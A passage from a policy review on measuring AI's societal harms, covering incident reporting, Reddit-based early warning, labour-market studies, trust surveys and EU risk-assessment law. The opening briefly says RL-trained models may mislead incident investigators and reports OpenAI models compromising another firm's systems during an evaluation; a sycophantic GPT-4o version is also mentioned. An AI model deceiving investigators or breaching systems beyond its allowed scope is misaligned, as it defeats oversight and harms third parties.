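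The developer of an open model cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so a reporting requirement for developers alone would miss such a worm. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that build products on a model and those that use them. They also want the reports to be collected independently, because some firms have a reason under the RAISE Act to avoid reporting, and models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results, have an incentive to mislead incident investigators.

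Events in the summer of 2026 support their point about independence. During a security evaluation with inadequate safeguards, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems. This prompted other developers, among the best-resourced in the industry, to look for similar incidents of their own, and they found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

The main difficulty with the proposal is volume. A duty that covered every business with an AI agent could overwhelm a small agency with reports of minor errors, such as cancelled meetings and misfiled invoices. Matias and Zhang call for common standards and for infrastructure that makes reporting easier. Standards would help the agency sort the reports, but easier reporting would increase their number, so the agency would need a good way to decide which to read first.

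### Lessons from drug safety and aviation

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, so that doctors could report suspected side effects, and patients can now do so too. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. Analysts don't try to read a drug's danger from the number of reports. They often compare proportions, using the *proportional reporting ratio*

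PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

where a is the number of reports that link the drug to a particular side effect, b is the number of its other reports, and c and d are the same figures for all other drugs.

An AI regulator could do the same with products. If 40 of 1,000 reports about one companion chatbot mention insomnia, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about other chatbots, the ratio is 4% / 1% = 4. That would justify an investigation even if nobody knew how many people used each chatbot. But it would not show that the chatbot keeps people awake. People who already sleep badly might prefer it because they want company at night, or a television programme about the problem might have prompted its users to report it.

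Aviation has a way to learn about mistakes that did no harm. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers on behalf of the US aviation regulator. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots can more easily trust NASA with an embarrassing story because it is not the regulator. Matias and Zhang want similar independence for AI.

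AI does not yet have a comparable reporting culture. The AI Incident Database invited companies to add official responses to incidents, as is common in cybersecurity, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that very few had done so.

The older systems also have more data on exposure. Aviation authorities can divide accidents by hours flown, and drug regulators can consult prescription records. The product involved is also easier to identify, because a patient can usually name the drug and a crashed aircraft has a registration number. But someone whose job application went unanswered may not know that AI was involved, let alone which model the employer's supplier was using at the time.

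### Early signals from public posts

People often complain online long before they would fill in a form. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and collected 575,000 about harm from AI. In about 8,500 of them, people grieved the loss or alteration of an AI companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. The reaction was visible within days. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this harm in any of the expert catalogues they reviewed.

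Their counts are rough. In a check of 100 posts, 15 of the 50 that the model had accepted were not about AI harm, and 1 of the 50 it had rejected was. Based on this check, Rowe and colleagues report that the model caught 97 per cent of relevant posts. But the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted, while half the sample came from each group, so the sample underrepresents the posts it missed. If 1 in 50 of all the rejected posts were about AI harm, the model would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught nearer 80 per cent.

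In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked whether public posts could have given early warning of emotional dependence. They studied 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Software identified recurring topics without a preset list, and a language model labelled them. Posts about attachment to ChatGPT or companionship with it rose from 0.6 per cent of the total in January 2023 to 3.8 per cent in April 2025. Posts about using it for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7 to 3 per cent by November 2025.

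Both trends turned upwards around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This timing is approximate, because the analysis allowed turning points only on the dates of 12 major releases. Shares of posts are a poor guide to shares of use. The share of posts about programming fell from 5 to 1.6 per cent, probably in part because this use had become too ordinary to post about.

To test whether anyone could have noticed at the time, Dai and colleagues replayed the data day by day through an automatic alarm. It works like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets every day that a topic's share of posts has risen more than 5 per cent above its earlier level. Each day the gambler's money is multiplied by

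1 + λ(x − μ)

where x is that day's share, μ is the earlier share plus the 5 per cent margin, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. If the topic has not really grown, the money does not grow on average either, so the chance that it ever reaches £10 is at most one in ten. The alarm goes off at £10.

Small changes take a long time to trigger it. If a topic rose from 2 to 3 per cent of posts and stayed there, even the largest bet would take more than eight months to turn £1 into £10. If the topic rose to 10 per cent instead, this would take about a month.

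The alarm for therapy posts went off as early as 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew an extremely sycophantic version of GPT-4o and the model's behaviour became a public controversy in April 2025. But Dai and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* article on AI therapy from 25 October, and OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in a document about GPT-4o that August. The October alarm was also for therapy, which Dai and colleagues found to be largely distinct from attachment, with only 364 posts carrying both labels. The posts could have shown that a known concern was growing, which is useful but less impressive than discovering it.

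The one-in-ten limit on the chance of a false alarm covers all the topics watched on one forum, for as long as the set of topics stays the same. An agency that watched 50 forums could expect up to five false alarms. It would also get many alarms about harmless topics that really were growing, because the test detects growth, not harm. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at about the same time as posts about therapy. The test can also miss things. With the topics that the software had identified by March 2023, the therapy alarm never went off.

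Reddit's users are also younger, more educated and more often male than the general population. More than 70 per cent of the posts in Rowe's collection describe harm to the person posting. The team's categories do not cover three of the 24 in the MIT AI Risk Repository, including the concentration of power.

### Harms without an event

McGregor and colleagues call their definition of an incident "eventy" because something has to have happened. The database has a separate category, *issues*, for alleged harms that have yet to occur or have gone undetected. But a slow harm, such as a loss of skill, fits neither category well because it may develop over years and have no specific date.

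Suppose that a translator who relies on AI loses 1 per cent of her remaining skill each month. After three years she has lost about 30 per cent, but no single month was noticeably worse than the one before. She has nothing to report and may not know about the loss, because her work with the AI is as good as ever. If the AI fails one day and she mistranslates a medical leaflet, the incident list will record an outage or a human error. The same applies to emotional dependence. The chatbot cases in Atherton's list involve suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous advice, whereas news outlets don't report that someone has drifted away from their friends.

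Even aviation, which has excellent incident reporting, needed other evidence to find a slow harm of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration found an increase in manual handling errors by examining data from normal flights as well as from incidents and accidents. In January 2013 it warned airlines that constant use of automatic flight systems could erode pilots' ability to recover an aircraft by hand, and encouraged them to let pilots fly manually more often.

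## Population statistics and opinion surveys

Statistical offices, tax authorities and payroll companies keep records on people whether or not anything has gone wrong. A translator who slowly loses her skill will never appear in an incident database, but if thousands of translators lose work, the lost income will show up in their tax returns. These records also cover people who have never used AI, so they can be used to find indirect effects of AI that a chatbot company's data would miss.

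The main difficulty is estimating what would have happened without AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eight months after the US central bank began to raise interest rates and just as technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom. A fall in the number of young programmers in the United States could therefore have several causes, and simply comparing the numbers before and after ChatGPT's release would mean attributing the whole fall to AI.

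### Comparing more and less exposed groups

Economists usually estimate what would have happened to a group without AI by looking at another group that AI affected less, a method called *difference-in-differences*. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first published in 2025) applies this method to records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million US workers each month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could help with, which labour economists call exposure. Exposure does not measure how much people in an occupation actually use AI. The table shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, with November 2022 set to 100.

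| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed (top two-fifths) | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Less exposed (bottom three-fifths) | 100 | 110 | +10 |

The difference between the two changes is −11 − 10 = −21 points. The ratio 89/110 is about 0.81, so employment in the more exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace.

Treating that 19 per cent as the effect of AI requires assuming *parallel trends*, meaning that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. If the exposed occupations would have shrunk to 95 anyway, for example because companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, AI would account for only 6 of the 21 points.

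The method also assumes that AI did not affect the comparison group. For example, if programming and shop work each employed 100 young people, and AI led ten would-be programmers to work in shops instead, programming would have 90 young workers and shops would have 110. The comparison would show a gap of 20 points, even though all 200 people still had jobs. If AI instead reduced both groups by 10 per cent, the comparison would show no gap.

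### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect, and their other results are more reassuring than the headline finding. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and experienced workers in exposed occupations kept pace with everyone else. The gap among young workers came from less hiring, not more dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, a pattern that AI would explain better than a general slump would.

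However, the groups did not move in parallel before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and it has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the fall had reversed the boom by late 2022 and has continued for more than three years since. That is a good argument that the fall is more than a reversal of the boom, but some lasting change other than AI could still be responsible.

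Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed and propose higher interest rates instead. The Stanford team argued in a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Their August revision supports this, since the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

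Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. If graduate jobs had problems unrelated to AI, such as students learning less during the pandemic, the smaller figure is more accurate. But AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may remove part of its real effect.

ADP's clients also differ from the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. The ADP sample contains only firms that existed throughout the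 period, and mostly larger ones, so young programmers who moved to start-ups would disappear from the data.

### Users and non-users in Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teaching, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who used chatbots with those who did not. Their study attracted attention in 2025 because it ruled out average effects on pay and hours above 1 per cent (FlowingData, 2025). The revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), rules out effects above 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release.

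Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. Records showed that the first group had already earned more before chatbots existed. With only a survey, researchers might have attributed the difference to chatbots.

Denmark also has fewer young workers in several exposed occupations than it used to. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their share of early-career staff any more than other workplaces did. Humlum and Vestergaard's margin of error allows a fall of at most a third of a percentage point at these workplaces, which make up 43 per cent of the total. The most that adoption could explain is therefore

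0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

of a fall of about 0.6 points, or roughly a quarter. This leaves out any effect on workplaces that did not adopt chatbots, for example if a firm froze hiring because it expected AI to do the work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard call this kind of unmeasured effect the "missing intercept". They give several reasons to think it was small, including that hardly any non-users believed chatbots had changed their pay.

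The survey did find one clear spillover. Ten per cent of teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had given them new work, mostly dealing with their students' use of it.

### A natural experiment with contract dates

Firms that adopt AI differ from firms that do not, and researchers can rarely assign AI to whole companies by lottery. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found something close to one. They studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub when it launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for businesses in January 2023. Buying new software takes a large firm months of legal and security checks, so many waited for their next scheduled contract review with GitHub. The firms had set those dates before Copilot went on sale, which makes the timing close to random. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

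A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. To get from the effect of a review to the effect of Copilot, Raymond and Dillon divided one difference by the other:

effect of Copilot = effect of the review on hiring / effect of the review on adoption

Suppose hiring falls by an average of 6 per cent across 100 similar firms after their reviews, and the reviews led 20 of them to adopt Copilot. If the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot adoption, those 20 firms must have cut hiring by an average of 6% / 0.2 = 30 per cent.

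Raymond and Dillon's actual estimate was a 29 per cent drop in technical hiring, from about 55 new workers per firm each quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Reviews before Copilot's launch did not affect technical hiring, and reviews after it did not affect hiring for non-technical jobs such as accounting, so firms were probably not just setting all their budgets at review time.

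This is the strongest evidence so far that AI has reduced demand for some young workers. But it covers only one product, up to mid-2025, and only firms that adopted the product because a review was due. The fall in hiring was also small relative to the firms' total staff, since sixteen fewer hires a quarter is 0.2 per cent of a workforce of 8,000. Raymond and Dillon found no rise in departures and no change in total technical staff over the first year.

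### Why the employment studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Raymond and Dillon showed this by running the usual methods on their own data. After ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at the firms that would eventually adopt Copilot fell 10 per cent relative to other firms, while their technical staff numbers rose 7 per cent. A researcher could have concluded that AI destroys jobs or creates them, depending on which measure they used. But these firms had hired unusually heavily in 2021, which made their later hiring look weak and their staff numbers look strong. Raymond and Dillon estimate that a wider slump in technical jobs accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022.

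Other studies differ because they measure different outcomes. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in US graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, even when it included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is compatible with the payroll results, because a graduate who takes a café job when nobody is hiring junior analysts is not unemployed, although she and the economy may both be worse off.

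The junior *share* of a workforce can also mislead. If a team of ten juniors and ten seniors hires five more seniors, the share of juniors falls from 50 to 40 per cent even though no junior has lost a job. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used job records from 41 countries and found that the junior share fell at foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI, mainly because the number of senior staff grew.

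Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Together, the studies are consistent with AI having had a fairly modest effect up to mid-2026, reducing hiring into some junior jobs, especially in programming, without causing mass unemployment. It is still unclear how far the effect extends beyond programming. The Danish records end in December 2024, and AI systems can now do far more than the chatbots those workers were using.

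These methods would be much harder to apply to emotional dependence, because there are no monthly records of friendships and the people most exposed to companion chatbots, such as teenagers, differ from everyone else in too many other ways. But comparing people by contract date might work. If a mobile phone company began to include a companion chatbot when customers renewed two-year contracts, researchers could compare loneliness among customers who renewed in spring with loneliness among those not due to renew until autumn.

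### Estimating how much text AI has written

Population data can also show how far AI has spread into everyday writing. It is hard to tell whether AI wrote any one letter, but much easier to estimate the share of AI text in a million letters, because language models use some words more often than people do. If P is the distribution of words in human text, Q the distribution in AI text and α the share of AI text, the mixture has the distribution

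(1 − α)P + αQ

Researchers can learn P from texts that predate ChatGPT and Q from texts they ask a language model to write. They then look for the α that best fits what they observe. Suppose that a certain word appears in 2 per cent of human sentences, 10 per cent of AI sentences and 4 per cent of the sentences in a new collection. Then

α = (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 25 per cent.

This is the same correction used for false alarms in usage records. In practice, researchers fit many words at once so that no single fashionable word determines the result.

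Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied the method to texts from January 2022 to September 2024, including 687,241 US consumers' financial complaints and 304 million job advertisements. By late 2024, AI had written or modified about 18 per cent of the text in the complaints, up to 24 per cent in corporate press releases, 14 per cent in United Nations press releases and just under 10 per cent in small firms' job advertisements. The study is also a chapter of the thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

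Growth had levelled off by 2024, perhaps because everyone who wanted AI help already had it. Liang and colleagues suggest that newer models may instead write in a less recognisable way. In the example above, if new models used the word in only 6 per cent of sentences, the true share would be (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 50 per cent, but researchers using the old Q would still report 25 per cent. The method therefore needs a new Q for each generation of models, and the published figures are now two years old. People may also pick up words from chatbots, which would push the estimate up.

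These estimates measure exposure rather than harm, since an AI-written complaint may be clearer than the one its sender would have written alone. They also help interpret other kinds of evidence. If AI makes complaints easier to write, a regulator may receive more of them even when companies treat customers no worse than before.

### How many people and firms use AI

Official adoption figures depend heavily on the question asked. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) quotes OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI in member countries more than doubled from 8.7 per cent in 2023. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey that gives a far higher number. The table compares these figures with the Danish survey of workers and US Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026.

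| Source | Who and what it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2025 | Firms that use AI | 20.2% |
| US Census Bureau, late 2026 | Businesses that use AI | about 25% |
| Genre and Parpais, early 2026 | French firms with at least 20 employees that use generative AI, even experimentally | 67% |
| OECD, 2025 | Individuals who have used generative AI | about 33% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, late 2024 | Workers who have ever used a chatbot at work, where the employer did nothing to promote it | 41% |
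| Humlum and Vestergaard, late 2024 | The same workers, daily use | 7% |

The difference in AI use between French firms and firms elsewhere is probably smaller than the threefold gap in the survey figures. The French survey leaves out the smallest firms, which use AI least, as well as shops and wholesalers, and it counts firms that are only trying AI out as users.

Small changes in wording can substantially change a survey's results, as the Census Bureau's series on AI use by businesses shows. The Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no. In late 2025 the Bureau began to ask about any business function instead, and the reported rate rose from around one business in ten to around one in six. Anyone who joined the two series without noticing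 the new wording would have seen a sudden boom in AI use.

The share of firms that use AI can also differ from the share of workers those firms employ. Suppose 90 firms have 5 employees each and 10 firms have 500 each. If all the large firms and 9 of the small ones use AI, then 19 per cent of firms use it, but those firms employ 93 per cent of the workers. An assessor who needs to know how many people AI reaches should start with the second figure, and then find out how many of those workers ever use it.

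### What trust surveys measure

People tend to report their own experience more reliably than they predict changes in the labour market. In Denmark, 97.7 per cent of chatbot users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, which matched the official records. In France, 62 per cent of people think AI puts jobs at risk, according to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). A government can use this figure to understand what worries its citizens, but it reflects a forecast by people with no special knowledge of the labour market.

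The largest survey of trust in AI is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Trust was higher in emerging economies (57 per cent) than in advanced ones (39 per cent).

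People in emerging economies often use the same AI products as people elsewhere, so their higher trust in AI does not show that it deserves more trust there. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that the goal should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. People should trust those who are competent, honest and reliable, and withhold trust from those who are not. For example, the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have been better off trusting him less.

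A survey's average trust score can be the same in the best possible case and the worst. Suppose a country has two medical chatbots, one reliable and one dangerous, and a survey asks people whether they trust each one. Half of the answers will express trust whether everybody trusts only the reliable chatbot or only the dangerous one. Somebody has to test the chatbots to determine which case it is.

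High trust can be a warning sign. In the Melbourne survey, 66 per cent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56 per cent said AI had led them to make mistakes. A company might welcome a rise in reported trust among these employees next year, even though they could well be making more mistakes.

O'Neill also objects to asking about trust in general. She might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. "AI" covers spam filters, cancer screening and companion chatbots, and someone asked a single question about all of them has to decide which one to think of.

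Low trust does not prove that a system is bad. People may distrust a good diagnostic tool because a different company's chatbot once invented a fact, or because they have read about a scandal abroad. But *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) argues that distrust can be justified even when a system passes every test. Its example is a health insurer that uses AI to predict illness and raises premiums accordingly. Independent agencies might certify the system, but a customer would still have good reason to be suspicious, because the insurer makes more money if the system overestimates the risk. An assessor who finds that people distrust such a system should ask them why before trying to reassure them, since their reasons may concern the insurer rather than the software.

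## Company risk assessments and disclosures

A health insurer that uses AI to set premiums can check how often its predictions are wrong, but its customers can only guess. Some laws now require companies to publish what could go wrong with their services or their business. These disclosures are hard to rely on because the company that knows most about a risk often has the most to lose by describing it.

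### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has extra rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These companies go through a yearly cycle, which *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes in detail:

1. Under Article 34, the company assesses the systemic risks that its service creates. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.
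2. Under Article 35, it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.
3. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks whether the company has met its duties. The company pays for the audit.
4. If the auditor finds shortcomings, the company writes an audit implementation report, in which it explains how it will correct them or why it refuses.
5. Under Article 42, it publishes all these reports.

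Article 34 of the DSA lists the kinds of systemic risk that every assessment must cover, including illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, and negative effects on elections, public debate, public health and mental well-being. The DSA does not define systemic risk itself. Several of the listed risks are effects on a society, so the DSA comes much closer to requiring a societal-level assessment than the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do.

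The assessments have no official method, however. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) looked at reports that eight platforms released between August 2024 and January 2025. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, used the same approach, and every other platform had its own. A "medium" risk at one company may therefore be a "high" risk at another, and nobody can add the ratings up.

### What the 2026 assessments contain

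In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the assessments and audits available by 1 December. Most companies had treated AI as an emerging threat a year earlier, but generative AI now comes up across all kinds of harm. Google, for instance, added the risk that users form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. This shows that Google considers emotional dependence a risk, but not how many people it affects.

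Even a precise figure can be hard to use. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell what share of all AI-generated videos on the platform this was. It would be 95 per cent if users had posted 80 million such videos, but only 8 per cent if they had posted a billion.

Companies also choose where to look for the source of a risk. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examines whether assessments attribute risks to misuse by outsiders or to the structure of the service. The Commission, for example, is investigating whether X's chatbot Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI features make such images easier to produce, but mostly discussed images that people make elsewhere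 and then post on X.

### Fines and preliminary findings

The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The table lists its main actions since late 2025. The companies can still contest the preliminary findings.

| Date | Company | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Lack of transparency | €120 million fine |
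| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| May 2026 | Temu | Poor assessment of risks from illegal products | €200 million fine |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products | €550 million fine |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated exposure to potentially harmful videos | Preliminary finding |
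| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

The fine against X was for transparency failures, Jahangir (2026) notes in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. Temu, an online marketplace, was fined for its risk assessment. The European Commission explained in *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. In October the Commission accepted a plan in which Temu promised an analysis of its own platform and "reliable metrics", according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The AliExpress fine was the largest under the Digital Services Act when Stan (2026) reported it in *AliExpress fine*.

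The November case against TikTok is the most relevant to slow harms. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compares the Commission's finding with TikTok's own 2025 assessment. TikTok had acknowledged that watching many similar videos can harm well-being even if every video follows TikTok's rules. It included this risk in a broad category with long hours of use and dangerous challenges, and rated the whole category medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them.

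Part of the evidence for the lower rating was the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok had removed. But TikTok's main countermeasure against rabbit holes was to spread out videos that break no rules, and removals do not measure whether that works. A teenager could watch 30 permitted videos about loneliness in one evening without affecting the removal figures. Isola points out that the relevant evidence would be how often, and for how long, people still receive such sequences.

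TikTok has broadly rejected the Commission's case, calling its February findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

Meta's case suggests that a company can identify the same risk every year without doing much about it. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission wrote that the risk from scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments.

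### Self-assessment and outside audit

A company that rates one of its own risks as high then has to address it, which may mean changing a feature that earns money. Suppose a safer feed would cost a platform €300 million a year in advertising. If its turnover is €20 billion, the largest possible fine is €1.2 billion. With a 20 per cent chance of that fine, the expected cost of keeping the current feed is €240 million, less than the lost advertising, so a company that cared only about money would keep it. Real companies also worry about bad publicity and their users, but they still have an incentive to rate a risk as medium instead of high.

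An outside audit can give readers more than the company's side, even if it doesn't change the company's position. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

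Pornhub's argument is partly about a spillover, since it concerns what happens on other sites. It may even be right. But neither Pornhub nor its auditor can test it with Pornhub's records, because people who leave disappear from them. Someone would have to measure traffic and harm across many sites before and after an age check. An audit of one service is no substitute for that. (The DSA does give approved researchers a route to platforms' data.)

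Scott and Jahangir add that the assessments and audits measure whether companies meet their duties under the DSA, not whether they keep users safe. A company could take every required step and still have a harmful product if those steps do not work.

### ChatGPT's first assessment

The DSA will soon produce new evidence about chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being.

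It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. The classification rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function, but many conversations involve no search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function could count as a "related system", which Article 34 also covers, but notes that the Commission classed Snapchat as a very large platform for its social networking, not its messaging. On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to consider someone who asks ChatGPT to look up a helpline number, but perhaps not the same person then confiding in it for three hours without triggering a search.

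### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also regulates systemic risk, but ties it to the abilities of particular models. Under Article 3(65), as Hacker and colleagues read it, a risk has to meet three conditions:

- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of its reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models.
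- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also classify a model individually if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Suppose ten companies each offer a companion chatbot to 20 million people in the EU, and each chatbot runs on a different model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Together they have 200 million users, counting people once for each chatbot they use. Yet no model reaches the AI Act's compute threshold and no service reaches the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, because neither threshold depends on the chatbots' combined effect. The Commission could still classify some of the models as having systemic risk, but it would have to judge them one at a time.

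Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that a risk meets the second condition only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. A risk that is just as great in older models would not qualify, however serious it was. Emotional dependence may well be such a risk. Many of the Reddit users who grieved for GPT-4o in February 2026 had stayed attached to it long after OpenAI released more capable models. Emotional dependence also fits the market condition badly, since the loss of a friendship has no obvious market value. Hacker and colleagues would drop both restrictions.

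The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their duties. It is voluntary, but following it makes compliance easier to show. For a model with systemic risk, the main steps before deciding whether the risk is acceptable are:

1. **Identification.** The provider considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also examine four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.
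2. **Modelling.** The provider works out how each identified risk could lead to harm.
3. **Estimation.** It estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be.

The provider must use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define them. In the first step, a provider could identify emotional dependence as a risk to public health or society. But it starts from its own model, so like each chatbot maker in the choir example, it might truthfully conclude that its contribution makes no difference.

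The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2025 and lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerns the separate rules for high-risk systems.

The two laws also overlap. Recital 118 of the AI Act says that when a very large platform or search engine has a model built into it, the risk work done under the DSA normally also counts for the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together. A recommendation system can show millions of people a chatbot's false claim that might otherwise have misled only one person.

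### Do cumulative risks fall between the laws?

*Collective Societal Risks* (April 2026), a report from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU law has a gap in covering harms that build up through lawful products. The report divides these harms into three kinds. *Informational* risks include the mass spread of misleading content, *cognitive* risks are slow changes in how people interpret what they see, and *behavioural* risks include designs that make people dependent.

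Product safety law mostly covers identifiable harm to individuals, and the AI Act concentrates on high-risk uses and certain banned practices. The Swedish report says the DSA is mainly about illegal content. It compares this to chemicals, where early EU laws covered one substance at a time and the EU later needed another system, REACH, to deal with combined exposure.

The claim about the DSA is too strong. Article 34 explicitly requires a company to consider how its recommendation system affects public debate, elections, public health and mental well-being. Kommerskollegium concedes in a footnote that the weakness lies "not in recognition, but in enforceability". The Commission has since brought its November case against TikTok over repeated exposure to videos that may break no rules. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that a Commission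 official told journalists the case addressed "a business model". If the finding stands, the DSA can deal with at least some cumulative harm within one service.

The argument is much stronger for harm that builds up across services. Article 34 requires each assessment to be specific to the company's own service, and Temu's reliance on information about its whole sector was one reason for its fine. That was fair, because Temu needed to know what was on its own site. But a company that follows the rule may never learn that its users also spend hours on competitors' services. The yearly EU report on the most prominent and recurring risks, required by Article 35, could show that many companies have listed emotional dependence, but not each person's total use across services.

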